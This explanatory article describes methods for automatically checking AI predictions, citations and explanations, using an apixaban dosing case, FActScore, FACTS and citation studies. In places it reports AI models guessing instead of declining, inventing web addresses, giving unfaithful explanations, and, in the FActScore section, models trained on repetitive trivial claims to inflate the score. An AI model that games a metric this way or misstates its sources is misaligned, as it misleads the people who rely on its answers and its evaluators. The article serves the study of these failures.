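# Automated checking of AI predictions against sources and explanations

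## What there is to check in an AI prediction

Automated checking of AI predictions means using software to test an AI system's answer, the sources it cites and the reasons it gives. A prediction here is any output that could be right or wrong, such as a diagnosis, a dose, a factual answer or a forecast.

Most of these systems are language models, programs that generate text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, from which they learn many facts. A model stores these facts in billions of numerical settings, with no record of where each one came from. It can therefore answer correctly without being able to trace the answer to a document, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its correct ones. A statement or reference that a model produces without basis in its sources or in fact is called a hallucination.

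In retrieval, software searches a document collection or the web before the model answers and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model can then add citations to its answer. Many models also write an explanation, either as steps before the answer or as a justification after it. But the model generates citations and explanations the same way it generates the answer, so they can be wrong too. A citation may point to a real document that doesn't contain the claim, and an explanation may list reasons that played no part in producing the answer.

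A verifier is a program that decides whether an output passes a check. It is often a language model that takes a claim and a source as input and returns a verdict. Verifiers sometimes pass wrong claims and flag right ones, so researchers report two figures: sensitivity, the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags, and specificity, the share of right claims that it passes. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a verifier that flagged every claim would have perfect sensitivity but would also flag every right claim.

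### One prescription and five questions

A patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The patient is 82 years old, weighs 58 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a high level suggests they are working poorly. A doctor asks an AI system for the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The system recommends 2.5 mg twice daily, cites the US drug label, and gives the patient's age and weight as its reasons.

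The label supports this. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis (apixaban), revised in April 2025, sets the dose at 5 mg twice daily for most patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the kind without certain heart valve diseases. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, body weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets the age and weight conditions, so the lower dose applies regardless of creatinine level.

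A pharmacist could confirm that in a minute. Software needs a more exact instruction than "check whether the answer is good," because that combines five questions that need different evidence.

| Question | As it applies to the apixaban answer | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Would a reader who accepts the label and the patient's record accept that the dose is 2.5 mg? | The claim and the cited texts |
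| Truth | Is 2.5 mg twice daily the right dose for this patient? | Evidence beyond the cited texts |
| Dependence | Would the model have answered differently without the label? | A way to rerun the model with the label removed |
| Faithfulness | Did the answer depend on age and weight, as the explanation has it? | Reruns with altered patient details, or access to the model's inner workings |
| Validity | If the patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg, does the lower dose follow? | The reasons, the conclusion and the rule that connects them |

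An answer can pass each of these checks and fail the next:

- **Support without truth.** If the recorded weight is a year old and the patient now weighs 66 kg, the label and the record still support 2.5 mg, but the right dose is 5 mg.
- **Truth without dependence.** The dose may be right although the model would have given it with no label in its input, having picked up the rule in training.
- **Dependence without faithfulness.** The model may have needed the label but misapplied it, lowering the dose for anyone over 80, so that the weight in its explanation had no effect on the answer.
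- **Faithfulness without validity.** The model may correctly report that it lowered the dose because the patient is over 80, which is not enough, since the label requires two conditions.

An explanation can also be valid but unfaithful. This would happen if the model copied 2.5 mg from an old prescription in the patient's chart and then wrote that the patient's age and weight justified that dose. The explanation would be valid because those two facts do justify the lower dose, but unfaithful because the model took the dose from the old prescription.

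Even whether a source supports a prediction can depend on how much of the source the verifier examines. Elsewhere in the label, the FDA advises against combining apixaban with certain drugs, such as the antifungal ketoconazole, in patients already taking 2.5 mg twice daily. If this patient takes ketoconazole, the passage on dosing supports the recommendation but a later passage rules it out. For patients on 5 mg, the FDA instead advises halving the dose when they take such a drug. An 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg, has the same creatinine level and takes ketoconazole should therefore also get 2.5 mg, but an explanation that attributed this dose to age and weight would be wrong.

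The answer also contains several claims (the patient's age, the patient's weight, the label's rule and the dose), so many checking systems first split an answer into statements they can test one by one.

### How often models guess

If models reliably declined to answer questions they would get wrong, there would be less to check. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, some models come close to this and others do not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields that include health, law and engineering. The models have no documents or search tools, and they are instructed to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

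A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, in millions of British thermal units per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted. From these grades comes the figure that the firm calls the hallucination rate:

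hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among a model's responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where it declined to answer. Artificial Analysis kept this definition in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, which dropped questions that had become too easy.

On the newer version, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

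These rates are percentages of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% applies to the other 52%, which comes to about two wrong answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis reported a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect) of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with a hallucination rate of 50%, that implies about 65 correct answers and 17 wrong ones per hundred. Opus answered more questions correctly than Argon but also gave roughly eight times as many wrong answers. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a wrong drug dose may do a lot.

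Models that know more still tend to guess when they don't know an answer. When the test first appeared in November 2025, the most accurate model scored 39%. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the harder version, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Yet Astra still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Jackson and colleagues attribute such guessing partly to how developers score models, since most benchmarks give a point for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance.

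The test does not measure how often a model errs when the right document is in its input, and the apixaban question is much easier when the model has the drug's label. But retrieval is only a partial remedy because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that misjudges what it knows may also fail to search when it should.

### Where the methods come from

Checking claims against evidence began as a job for journalists. Thorne (2022) notes in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* that reporters and researchers at news organisations verify statements before and after publication, and that a single claim can take them hours or days. They could not keep up with the volume of misinformation online, and journalists themselves called for automation. In 2014, Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel defined fact-checking as a formal task for computers.

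Most later systems follow the design of FEVER, a dataset and shared competition based on Wikipedia that Thorne and colleagues introduced in 2018. Earlier versions of the task often left out the search for evidence, but FEVER required systems to find evidence before judging a claim, as human fact-checkers do. One group of annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, then altered the claims to change their meaning. Another group looked for evidence and labeled each claim "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information".

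The third label matters in practice. Suppose the claim is that the apixaban patient should get 2.5 mg, and the record gives no weight. Age counts towards the lower dose and creatinine does not, so the dose depends on the missing weight, and the correct verdict is that the evidence does not decide the claim. If the record gave a weight of 70 kg, the verdict would be "refuted". Researchers in this field usually describe the task as predicting whether a claim is true, but FEVER's labels record how a claim relates to the text of Wikipedia. In the terms used above, this is support, which amounts to truth only where Wikipedia is right and complete.

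Some verifiers trained on FEVER learned to guess the label from the wording of the claim alone. Thorne gives an example in which researchers rewrote the evidence to contradict the claim, and the model's verdict stayed the same.

That problem persists in more recent comparisons. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tests nine systems on four sets of claims. On one set, climate claims from social media, the most accurate system was a model that saw only the claim and no evidence. It chose the right label 62% of the time, beating the top two systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition, both of which searched for evidence. The wording of the claims probably gave away some of the labels, and poor search results probably caused errors in the systems that relied on them. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with evidence that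 human annotators had chosen, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. The general-purpose language models in the comparison were versions of Llama 3.1, which is old for 2026, so the absolute scores probably understate what the best current verifiers can do.

A separate body of research has tried to explain why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Much of it concerned models that return a score, such as a patient's risk of disease. Feature attribution, a common technique, divides the score among the inputs, so a doctor can see how much came from age and how much from a scan. Some attribution methods produced convincing pictures that barely changed when researchers changed the model or the data.

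The language researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg drew the distinction the field now uses between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output. "Age and weight" is a highly plausible explanation of the apixaban dose because it matches the drug's label. But a reader cannot tell from this whether the explanation is faithful, because that depends on how the model produced the dose. One way to test faithfulness is to change the weight to 90 kg and see whether the dose changes.

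An AI model's explanation of a prediction can give weight to data the model did not have. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used a model to predict, from the records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. The study hid the results of up to four costly tests, had the model predict from the rest, and then restored the hidden results to see what they changed. Between 12% and 23% of the weight in the model's explanations fell on tests whose results were hidden, depending on how the model filled the gaps.

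Language models then turned these attributions into reports for clinicians. Without special instructions, the openly available models acknowledged a missing test only 48% of the time. Their statements about whether doing the test would change the prediction, perhaps the most useful part of such a report, were mostly wrong. Kamalov then added a verifier that checked each report's claims against the prediction model's behaviour. With it, the openly available models got 69% of those statements right, and a proprietary model got 99.9% right. The verifier missed most of the errors about whether a finding had raised or lowered the predicted risk.

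## Splitting an answer into claims

A verifier that gives a single verdict on a long answer can easily miss an error, because most of the surrounding text agrees with the source. Suppose the apixaban answer were a full page that agreed with the label and the patient's record on everything except the dose, which it gave as 5 mg. Splitting the answer into claims avoids this problem because the verifier has to judge the dose separately.

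Whole sentences are usually too big to check as single claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, divided biographies written by ChatGPT into single pieces of information and counted an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others, so a single verdict on the sentence would have been wrong about part of it.

Splitting an answer into claims also makes it easier to fix. Wyvern (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) is a system that writes technical reports from web pages. It splits each finished paragraph into claims and checks them against summaries of the sources that the paragraph cites. If a claim seems unsupported, Wyvern checks it against the full text of those sources, and corrects or deletes it if it fails again.

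### From sentences to claims

A language model usually does the splitting. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a small model process each answer in a series of steps. Suppose we apply similar steps to this answer in the apixaban example: "The patient is 82 and weighs 58 kg. They meet at least two of the label's three conditions, so the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. It is a convenient drug to take."

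1. Split the sentences. The opening sentence becomes "The patient is 82" and "The patient weighs 58 kg". The next one contains a statement about the label's conditions and a dose.
2. Replace pronouns and incomplete names. "They" becomes "the patient", and "the label" becomes "the US label for apixaban".
3. Restore lost dates and conditions. The weight needs the date of the measurement, and the dose needs the disease. The FDA also recommends 2.5 mg twice daily after a hip or knee replacement, without any condition on age or weight. If the claim leaves out atrial fibrillation, a verifier could find support for it in the passage on surgery.
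4. Drop opinions. No source can settle whether a drug is "convenient", although a verifier could check how many times a day the patient has to take it.
5. Check that each claim stands alone. Someone who sees only the claim should know what to look for in the sources.

The result is a list like this:

- The patient is 82 years old.
- The patient weighed 58 kg on the date in the record.
- For nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, the US label sets the apixaban dose at 2.5 mg twice daily in patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, and serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more.
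- The patient should take 2.5 mg of apixaban twice daily for nonvalvular atrial fibrillation.

The dosing rule is long for a single claim, and a model with instructions to make claims as small as possible might break it up:

- The label lowers the dose for patients aged 80 or over.
- The label lowers the dose for patients who weigh 60 kg or less.
- The label lowers the dose for patients with a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

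Every number here comes from the label, but all three claims are false because the split dropped "at least two of". A lenient verifier will pass them because it finds the same words in the label. Following them, a doctor would give an 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has healthy kidneys half the right dose. A strict verifier will flag all three claims and report three errors in a correct answer.

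Splitting can also leave claims that are true but useless. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998", which a bad split turns into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both claims would pass a check even if the year were wrong.

One safeguard is to compare each claim with the sentence it came from. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that the original text supported only 86% of the claims produced by one splitting method, and recommends discarding the rest. This filter would remove the three bad claims about apixaban, but the dosing rule would then go unchecked.

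When a model rewrites a claim so that it stands alone, it may silently correct the error that the verifier is supposed to find. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, therefore tell their model to copy claims exactly as written, even implausible ones. However, this separates some pronouns from the names they refer to, so the verifier reports contradictions where there are none. Oukelmoun et al. describe this as the main bottleneck in their system.

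*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to avoid the choice between copying and rewriting. Its method collects evidence for the separate parts of a claim (who, what, when, where, why and how), then scores that evidence against the full claim so that the score reflects the claim's conditions. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

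### FActScore and how to inflate it

The most widely used way of turning verdicts on claims into a score is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one answer, it is

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over its answers, leaving out any questions it declined. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and had human annotators split the biographies into claims and check each one against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. The scores of these early systems are a poor guide to how current models would do.

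Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each of the three systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But this score can be nearly right even if many of the verdicts are wrong, because wrongly passed claims and wrongly flagged ones cancel out. A verifier that chose at random would have given InstructGPT 50%, only 7.5 points above the human score.

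The formula weights every claim equally and does not count what an answer leaves out. If an answer about apixaban makes four claims and only the dose is wrong, it scores 75%. Adding six correct claims such as "apixaban is a drug" and "the patient is a person" raises the score to 90%, even though the dose is still wrong.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that this is easy to exploit. A biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score, and models trained to produce obvious or repetitive text can score above 80% without showing substantial knowledge. This matters because developers have trained models to raise such scores.

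Their remedy, Core, selects which claims to count. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of the kind in question, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim a weight:

weight = −log P(claim | obvious statements)

Here P is the probability that the claim is true, given the obvious statements. "Biden is a human" is nearly certain, so its weight is close to zero, while a specific date of birth gets a high weight. Core then removes repetition by considering only sets of claims in which no claim implies another, and picking the set with the greatest total weight.

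Core also stops a model from gaining credit by listing every possibility. If an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary split yields one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the answer scores zero.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

Studies of whether splitting makes verifiers more accurate have reached conflicting results. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that the outcome depends on which evidence the verifier sees with each part. They split 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events into 1,169 smaller ones. Annotators judged each small claim against news articles from around the time of the event and marked the sentences that settled it.

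A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether the original claims were true or false, leaving aside those that the dataset lists as unverified. The researchers measured its performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to how well a model handles true and false claims. Given the whole claim and all the evidence, without any splitting, the model scored 0.564. With splitting, the results were:

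| Verdicts supplied for the small claims | All evidence repeated for each claim | Only the matching evidence for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts from annotators | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| No verdicts | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Verdicts predicted by Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Splitting clearly helped only when each small claim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict. Repeating all the evidence after each claim brought little or no benefit, and did serious harm when the verdicts were unreliable. Splitting without matched evidence or verdicts lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, a larger set of claims from many fields, but made no significant difference on a set of claims about COVID-19.

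The best score, 0.627, is an upper limit because people had chosen the evidence and judged every part. When the model had to predict those verdicts itself, still using evidence people had chosen, it scored 0.596. That is 0.032 higher than the score without splitting, but results varied by about that much from run to run. The study therefore does not show whether a fully automatic system would benefit from splitting.

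Akhter and colleagues also argue that a cautious model, which often leaves a small claim undecided, does less harm than one that commits to wrong verdicts. Their evidence for this is weak. With matched evidence, a more cautious model's verdicts led to a score of 0.584, slightly below the 0.596 from Qwen's verdicts, and results varied widely between runs.

Oukelmoun and colleagues found a larger effect with HallDetect, which checks a text for errors against its source, such as a summary against the original news article. A small language model lists up to ten claims from the summary. HallDetect then cuts the article into pieces of five sizes, from the whole text down to a sixteenth of it. A second model estimates how likely each piece is to support or contradict each claim. A claim's score is its highest probability of support minus its highest probability of contradiction. If any claim scores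 zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole summary.

The same second model caught only 52% of the faulty news summaries when it compared each summary as a whole with its article. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but it also raised more false alarms. Of the summaries HallDetect flagged, 58% to 64% were faulty, compared with 83% for the whole-text check.

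False alarms are hard to avoid when a single bad claim is enough to reject a whole answer. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of correct claims, and its mistakes are independent, an answer with ten correct claims has a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from splitting the summary, since HallDetect splits the article too, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. A rival method compares a summary with five newly generated ones, without splitting anything. It caught 98% to 100% of the faulty summaries, and 53% to 58% of its flags were right, so HallDetect's advantage over it was about five to seven percentage points. On summaries of dialogue, more than three quarters of HallDetect's flags were false alarms.

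### Which claims matter

One of the Twitter posts in Akhter and colleagues' study reported that a Germanwings jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were actually 150 people on board. If the post is split into four claims, three are true and one is false, which would give it a FActScore of 75%. HallDetect's rule would flag the post if the verifier caught the wrong number, while the dataset counts it as true. The post gave the right answer to readers who wanted to know whether the plane had crashed, but not to those who wanted to know how many people were on board.

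Niwa and colleagues built a test, JSFactCheckBench, that records how much each claim matters to the question. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, collected 170 answers from eleven language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Three annotators labeled each claim "main" if it directly answered all or part of the question, "sub" if it only added related information, and "irrelevant" otherwise. For example, if the question is whether ambulances are free in Japan, "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge" is a main claim, and "Medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee" is a sub claim.

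About 25% of the claims were main claims and 65% were sub claims, or side remarks, so a verifier's overall score mostly reflects its accuracy on sub claims. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as verifiers: four small Japanese ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Even when given the page that contained the answer, all six were less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The gap was statistically significant for three of them. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75%, but its accuracy on main claims was about 67%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1.

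The test also gives each claim a reference date, on which the claim has to be true. This is because 46% of the questions have answers that can change, for instance when a company changes its policy or a regulator makes a decision. The reference date is normally the day the researchers collected the evidence. Telling the verifier this date significantly changed the scores of three of the six models.

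Annotators could use evidence only from an approved list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations. The list excluded two fact-checking sites, because an article there might already contain the verdict. Nearly every claim came with at least one page from the list, but for 29% of claims the pages were not enough to decide whether the claim was true. Another 9% were opinions or other statements that no evidence could settle, even though the splitting procedure was supposed to leave only verifiable claims.

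The verifiers did best when the researchers gave them the exact passage an annotator had relied on, with macro-F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.77. When the verifiers had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten pages, their scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71.

Adding the original question and the full answer to the verifier's input had a larger effect on the four small models. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labeled 54% of claims as supported when its input contained the claim and the deciding passage, and 93% when the input also included the answer. It was instructed to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but it seems to have used the answer as evidence that the claim was true. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected.

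## Whether a cited source supports the claim

Support has an exact definition in a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, state it for a claim s, a set of cited passages P and a time t:

A source supports a claim if a generic reader, interpreting the claim as made at a given time, would affirm with a chosen level of confidence that "According to the source, [claim]".

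The claim has to stand alone, as in the splitting steps described earlier. "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" qualifies, but "He was 25 years old" does not. The time also matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which has been true only since November 2016.

A source can support a claim that is false, as with the apixaban dose based on an outdated weight. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition and treat source quality as a separate measurement.

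A source can also be relevant to a claim without supporting it. The apixaban label is relevant to any claim about the drug's dose, including wrong ones. And a source can support a claim even if the model never used it.

### Partial support, two sources and arithmetic

A source often supports most of a claim but not all of it. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to count partial support as a failure, along with misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail. By this rule, the drug's label does not support "The dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice daily", because the claim leaves out the patients who need the lower dose.

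Other claims need two sources. The label contains nothing about this patient, and the patient's record contains no dosing rule, so neither alone supports the 2.5 mg dose. The definition allows for this because P can include several passages. But a verifier that compares the claim with one source at a time will report two failures for a claim that the sources together fully support.

When checking a claim takes arithmetic or background knowledge, the verdict depends on the reader. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Similarly, a hospital might record the patient's creatinine as 97 micromoles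 per litre. A pharmacist would recognise this as 1.1 mg/dL, below the label's threshold of 1.5, but many readers would not.

Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example. The annotators first decided, without seeing the source, whether they understood the output, because people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps in the output. Agreement among the annotators was moderate to high, but they could set aside any source that required expert knowledge, so the result may not carry over to drug labels.

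### Checking links

The easiest way to check a citation is to request its web address and see whether a page comes back. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had existed and gone offline. They counted addresses with no archived copy as invented.

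Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% were probably invented. Rao and colleagues regard the figures for invented addresses as lower bounds, but their method can also overcount, because it treats a real page that the archive never saved as invented.

A Google deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13%. Together, the two deep research agents in the study invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%, less than the ordinary search models. The higher combined rate therefore mostly reflects Google's agent rather than deep research agents in general.

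Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models gave about 110 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of those pages. If the models had copied the addresses from search results, some would probably have led to pages that once existed. This suggests that the models made up the addresses, although Rao and colleagues could not inspect how the products work.

In a larger test with questions from 32 fields, the rate of dead links also varied by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4% in mathematics and 17% in health care and medicine. GPT-5.1 (7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (5%) had lower rates in that field.

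Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave these three models a link-checking tool, urlhealth, and let them replace bad links before finishing an answer. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

These figures are slightly too favorable. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the final links, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. When the researchers opened 600 of these links in a real browser, 89% led to a live or blocked page. Counting the other 11% as dead would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead links. The tool also flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6% figure. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

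### Checking quotations

Checking that a link works reveals little about what is on the page. Requiring the model to quote the passage it relies on can tie a claim more closely to its source, because software can then check the quotation without a language model.

*Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial admitted patients with localized cancer, patients whose cancer had spread, both or neither. They also had to copy a supporting passage from the abstract, unless they replied that the abstract was unclear. A program then searched the abstract for the passage as one unbroken string, ignoring differences in spacing and any quotation marks around the passage.

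Between 83% and 91% of runs produced a word-for-word quotation. When the model gave a quotation, it was exact 97% to 99% of the time. The model therefore rarely invented quotations when it had the text in its input. The check can also reject harmless quotations, for instance if the model joins two passages or corrects a typing error.

An exact quotation can still be poor evidence. The same three models then acted as judges. Given only an answer and its quotation, they rated the quotation as supporting the answer in 48% to 79% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest support rates, at 48% to 59%, but gave the most accurate answers. It often classified the trial correctly but quoted a passage that didn't establish the classification.

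For example, the apixaban label recommends 5 mg twice daily for most patients. Quoting that sentence would pass a quotation check even if the model used it to justify 5 mg for the 82-year-old who needs 2.5 mg.

Judging the quotations helped find wrong answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, keeping only the answers with quotations that a judge accepted raised macro-F1 from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge. However, 27% to 33% of its answers then had to go to a person or be thrown away. Windisch and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with those of human experts, so the support rates are approximate.

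### How a verifier decides

To decide whether a passage supports a claim, software has to compare their meanings. The two main tools are entailment models and language-model judges.

An entailment model is a classifier. Developers train it on many pairs of texts with three labels like FEVER's: support, contradiction and open. Given a new passage and claim, the model computes a score z for each of the three labels and turns the scores into probabilities:

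P(support) = exp(z_support) ÷ [exp(z_support) + exp(z_contradict) + exp(z_open)]

With scores of 2.0 for support, −1.0 for contradiction and 0.5 for open, the probability of support is 79%. Whoever runs the check then chooses a threshold, which serves as the "chosen level of confidence" in the definition of support. This claim passes at a threshold of 70% but fails at 90%. In Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, developers submit a similar citation threshold along with an answer and a list of facts.

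Most entailment models are small and need little compute, but many can process only short texts. A verifier therefore has to split a long source into pieces, as HallDetect does. This may separate a rule from its exceptions, such as the label's dosing passage from its later advice on ketoconazole.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model given instructions that describe what counts as support. It usually writes a short justification and then a verdict, such as "supported", for a program to read. A judge can take in a much longer source than most entailment models can, combine several passages and do arithmetic. But its verdicts can change a lot with the wording of its instructions, as tests of the judges in FACTS show.

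### The FACTS grounding test

FACTS is Google DeepMind's set of four tests of factual accuracy. One of them, FACTS Grounding, measures whether a long answer is based only on a document in the model's input. The other three cover questions answered from memory, questions that require a web search, and questions about images. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private.

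Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how the grounding test works:

1. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request such as a summary, and an instruction to use only that document.
2. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately decide whether the document supports the whole answer. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it, although statements that need no source don't count.
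3. The judges also reject answers that avoid the request. For example, a summary of the pros and cons of wind energy fails if it merely calls wind energy clean and renewable, with "some challenges too".
4. Each judge's score is the percentage of answers it passes, and the final score is the average of the two.

Using judges from two companies is meant to reduce the effect of a model favouring its own answers. It can't remove errors that both judges make.

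Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers. They report precision and recall, from which one can work out the sensitivity and specificity of each judge:

| Judge | Unsupported answers flagged (sensitivity) | Supported answers passed (specificity) | Verdicts matching the human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 15% | 99% | 81% |
| GPT-5, old instructions | 28% | 93% | 79% |
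| GPT-5, new instructions | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 49% | 83% | 76% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human ratings most often but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. Its overall agreement was high because 79% of the answers were supported, so a judge that passed every answer would have been right that often. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose their judges by macro-F1 instead. The table also shows that a slightly modified prompt more than doubled the share of unsupported answers that GPT-5 flagged, but made it reject many more good answers.

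These errors affect what a FACTS score means. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% of the answers that people considered supported, and GPT-5 passed 73%. If those rates held for the leaderboard, a model that always gave supported answers would score only about 78%.

The best scores are already close to that. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the grounding test with 74%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 69%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had reached 76%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Differences between models' scores at this level may be due as much to the judges' mistakes as to the models' own.

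### How often citations fail

FACTS gives the model a single document and does not test whether each claim has the right citation. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) studied citations to the open web by having 14 models search it and write reports on research questions drawn from a pool of 130. A program split the reports into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations, downloaded the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

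For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of this gap, since practically all its links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but only 48% of its citations passed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 77%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%. The three open models scored between 24% and 51% and produced a report with valid citations for at most 40% of the questions.

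A reader who clicks a few links and finds working pages about the right subject could therefore easily overestimate how well the sources support a report. But the fact check is strict, and several features of its design make the citations look worse than they are.

One problem is how the program matches citations with sentences. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. Suppose an answer gives the patient's age, then the patient's weight, then the dosing rule with a citation to the label. The program would also check the age and weight against the label, which contains neither, and would report two failures even though the citation is correct.

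The judge also compares each sentence with one cited page at a time, so it can reject claims that are supported only by two sources together. This probably affects research reports more than short answers, because reports are meant to combine information from different sources.

A citation fails if the page contradicts the claim, if the page does not mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. This is reasonable for a test of support, since readers who follow a citation expect to find the claim there. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, but some of the 52% of its cited claims that failed may have been true claims with the wrong citation.

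For the relevance check, the program also cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, about 800 words. The paper does not mention such a limit for the fact check. If the fact check had the same limit, the judge would have failed any claim whose support came later on the page, as it often does in scientific papers and drug labels.

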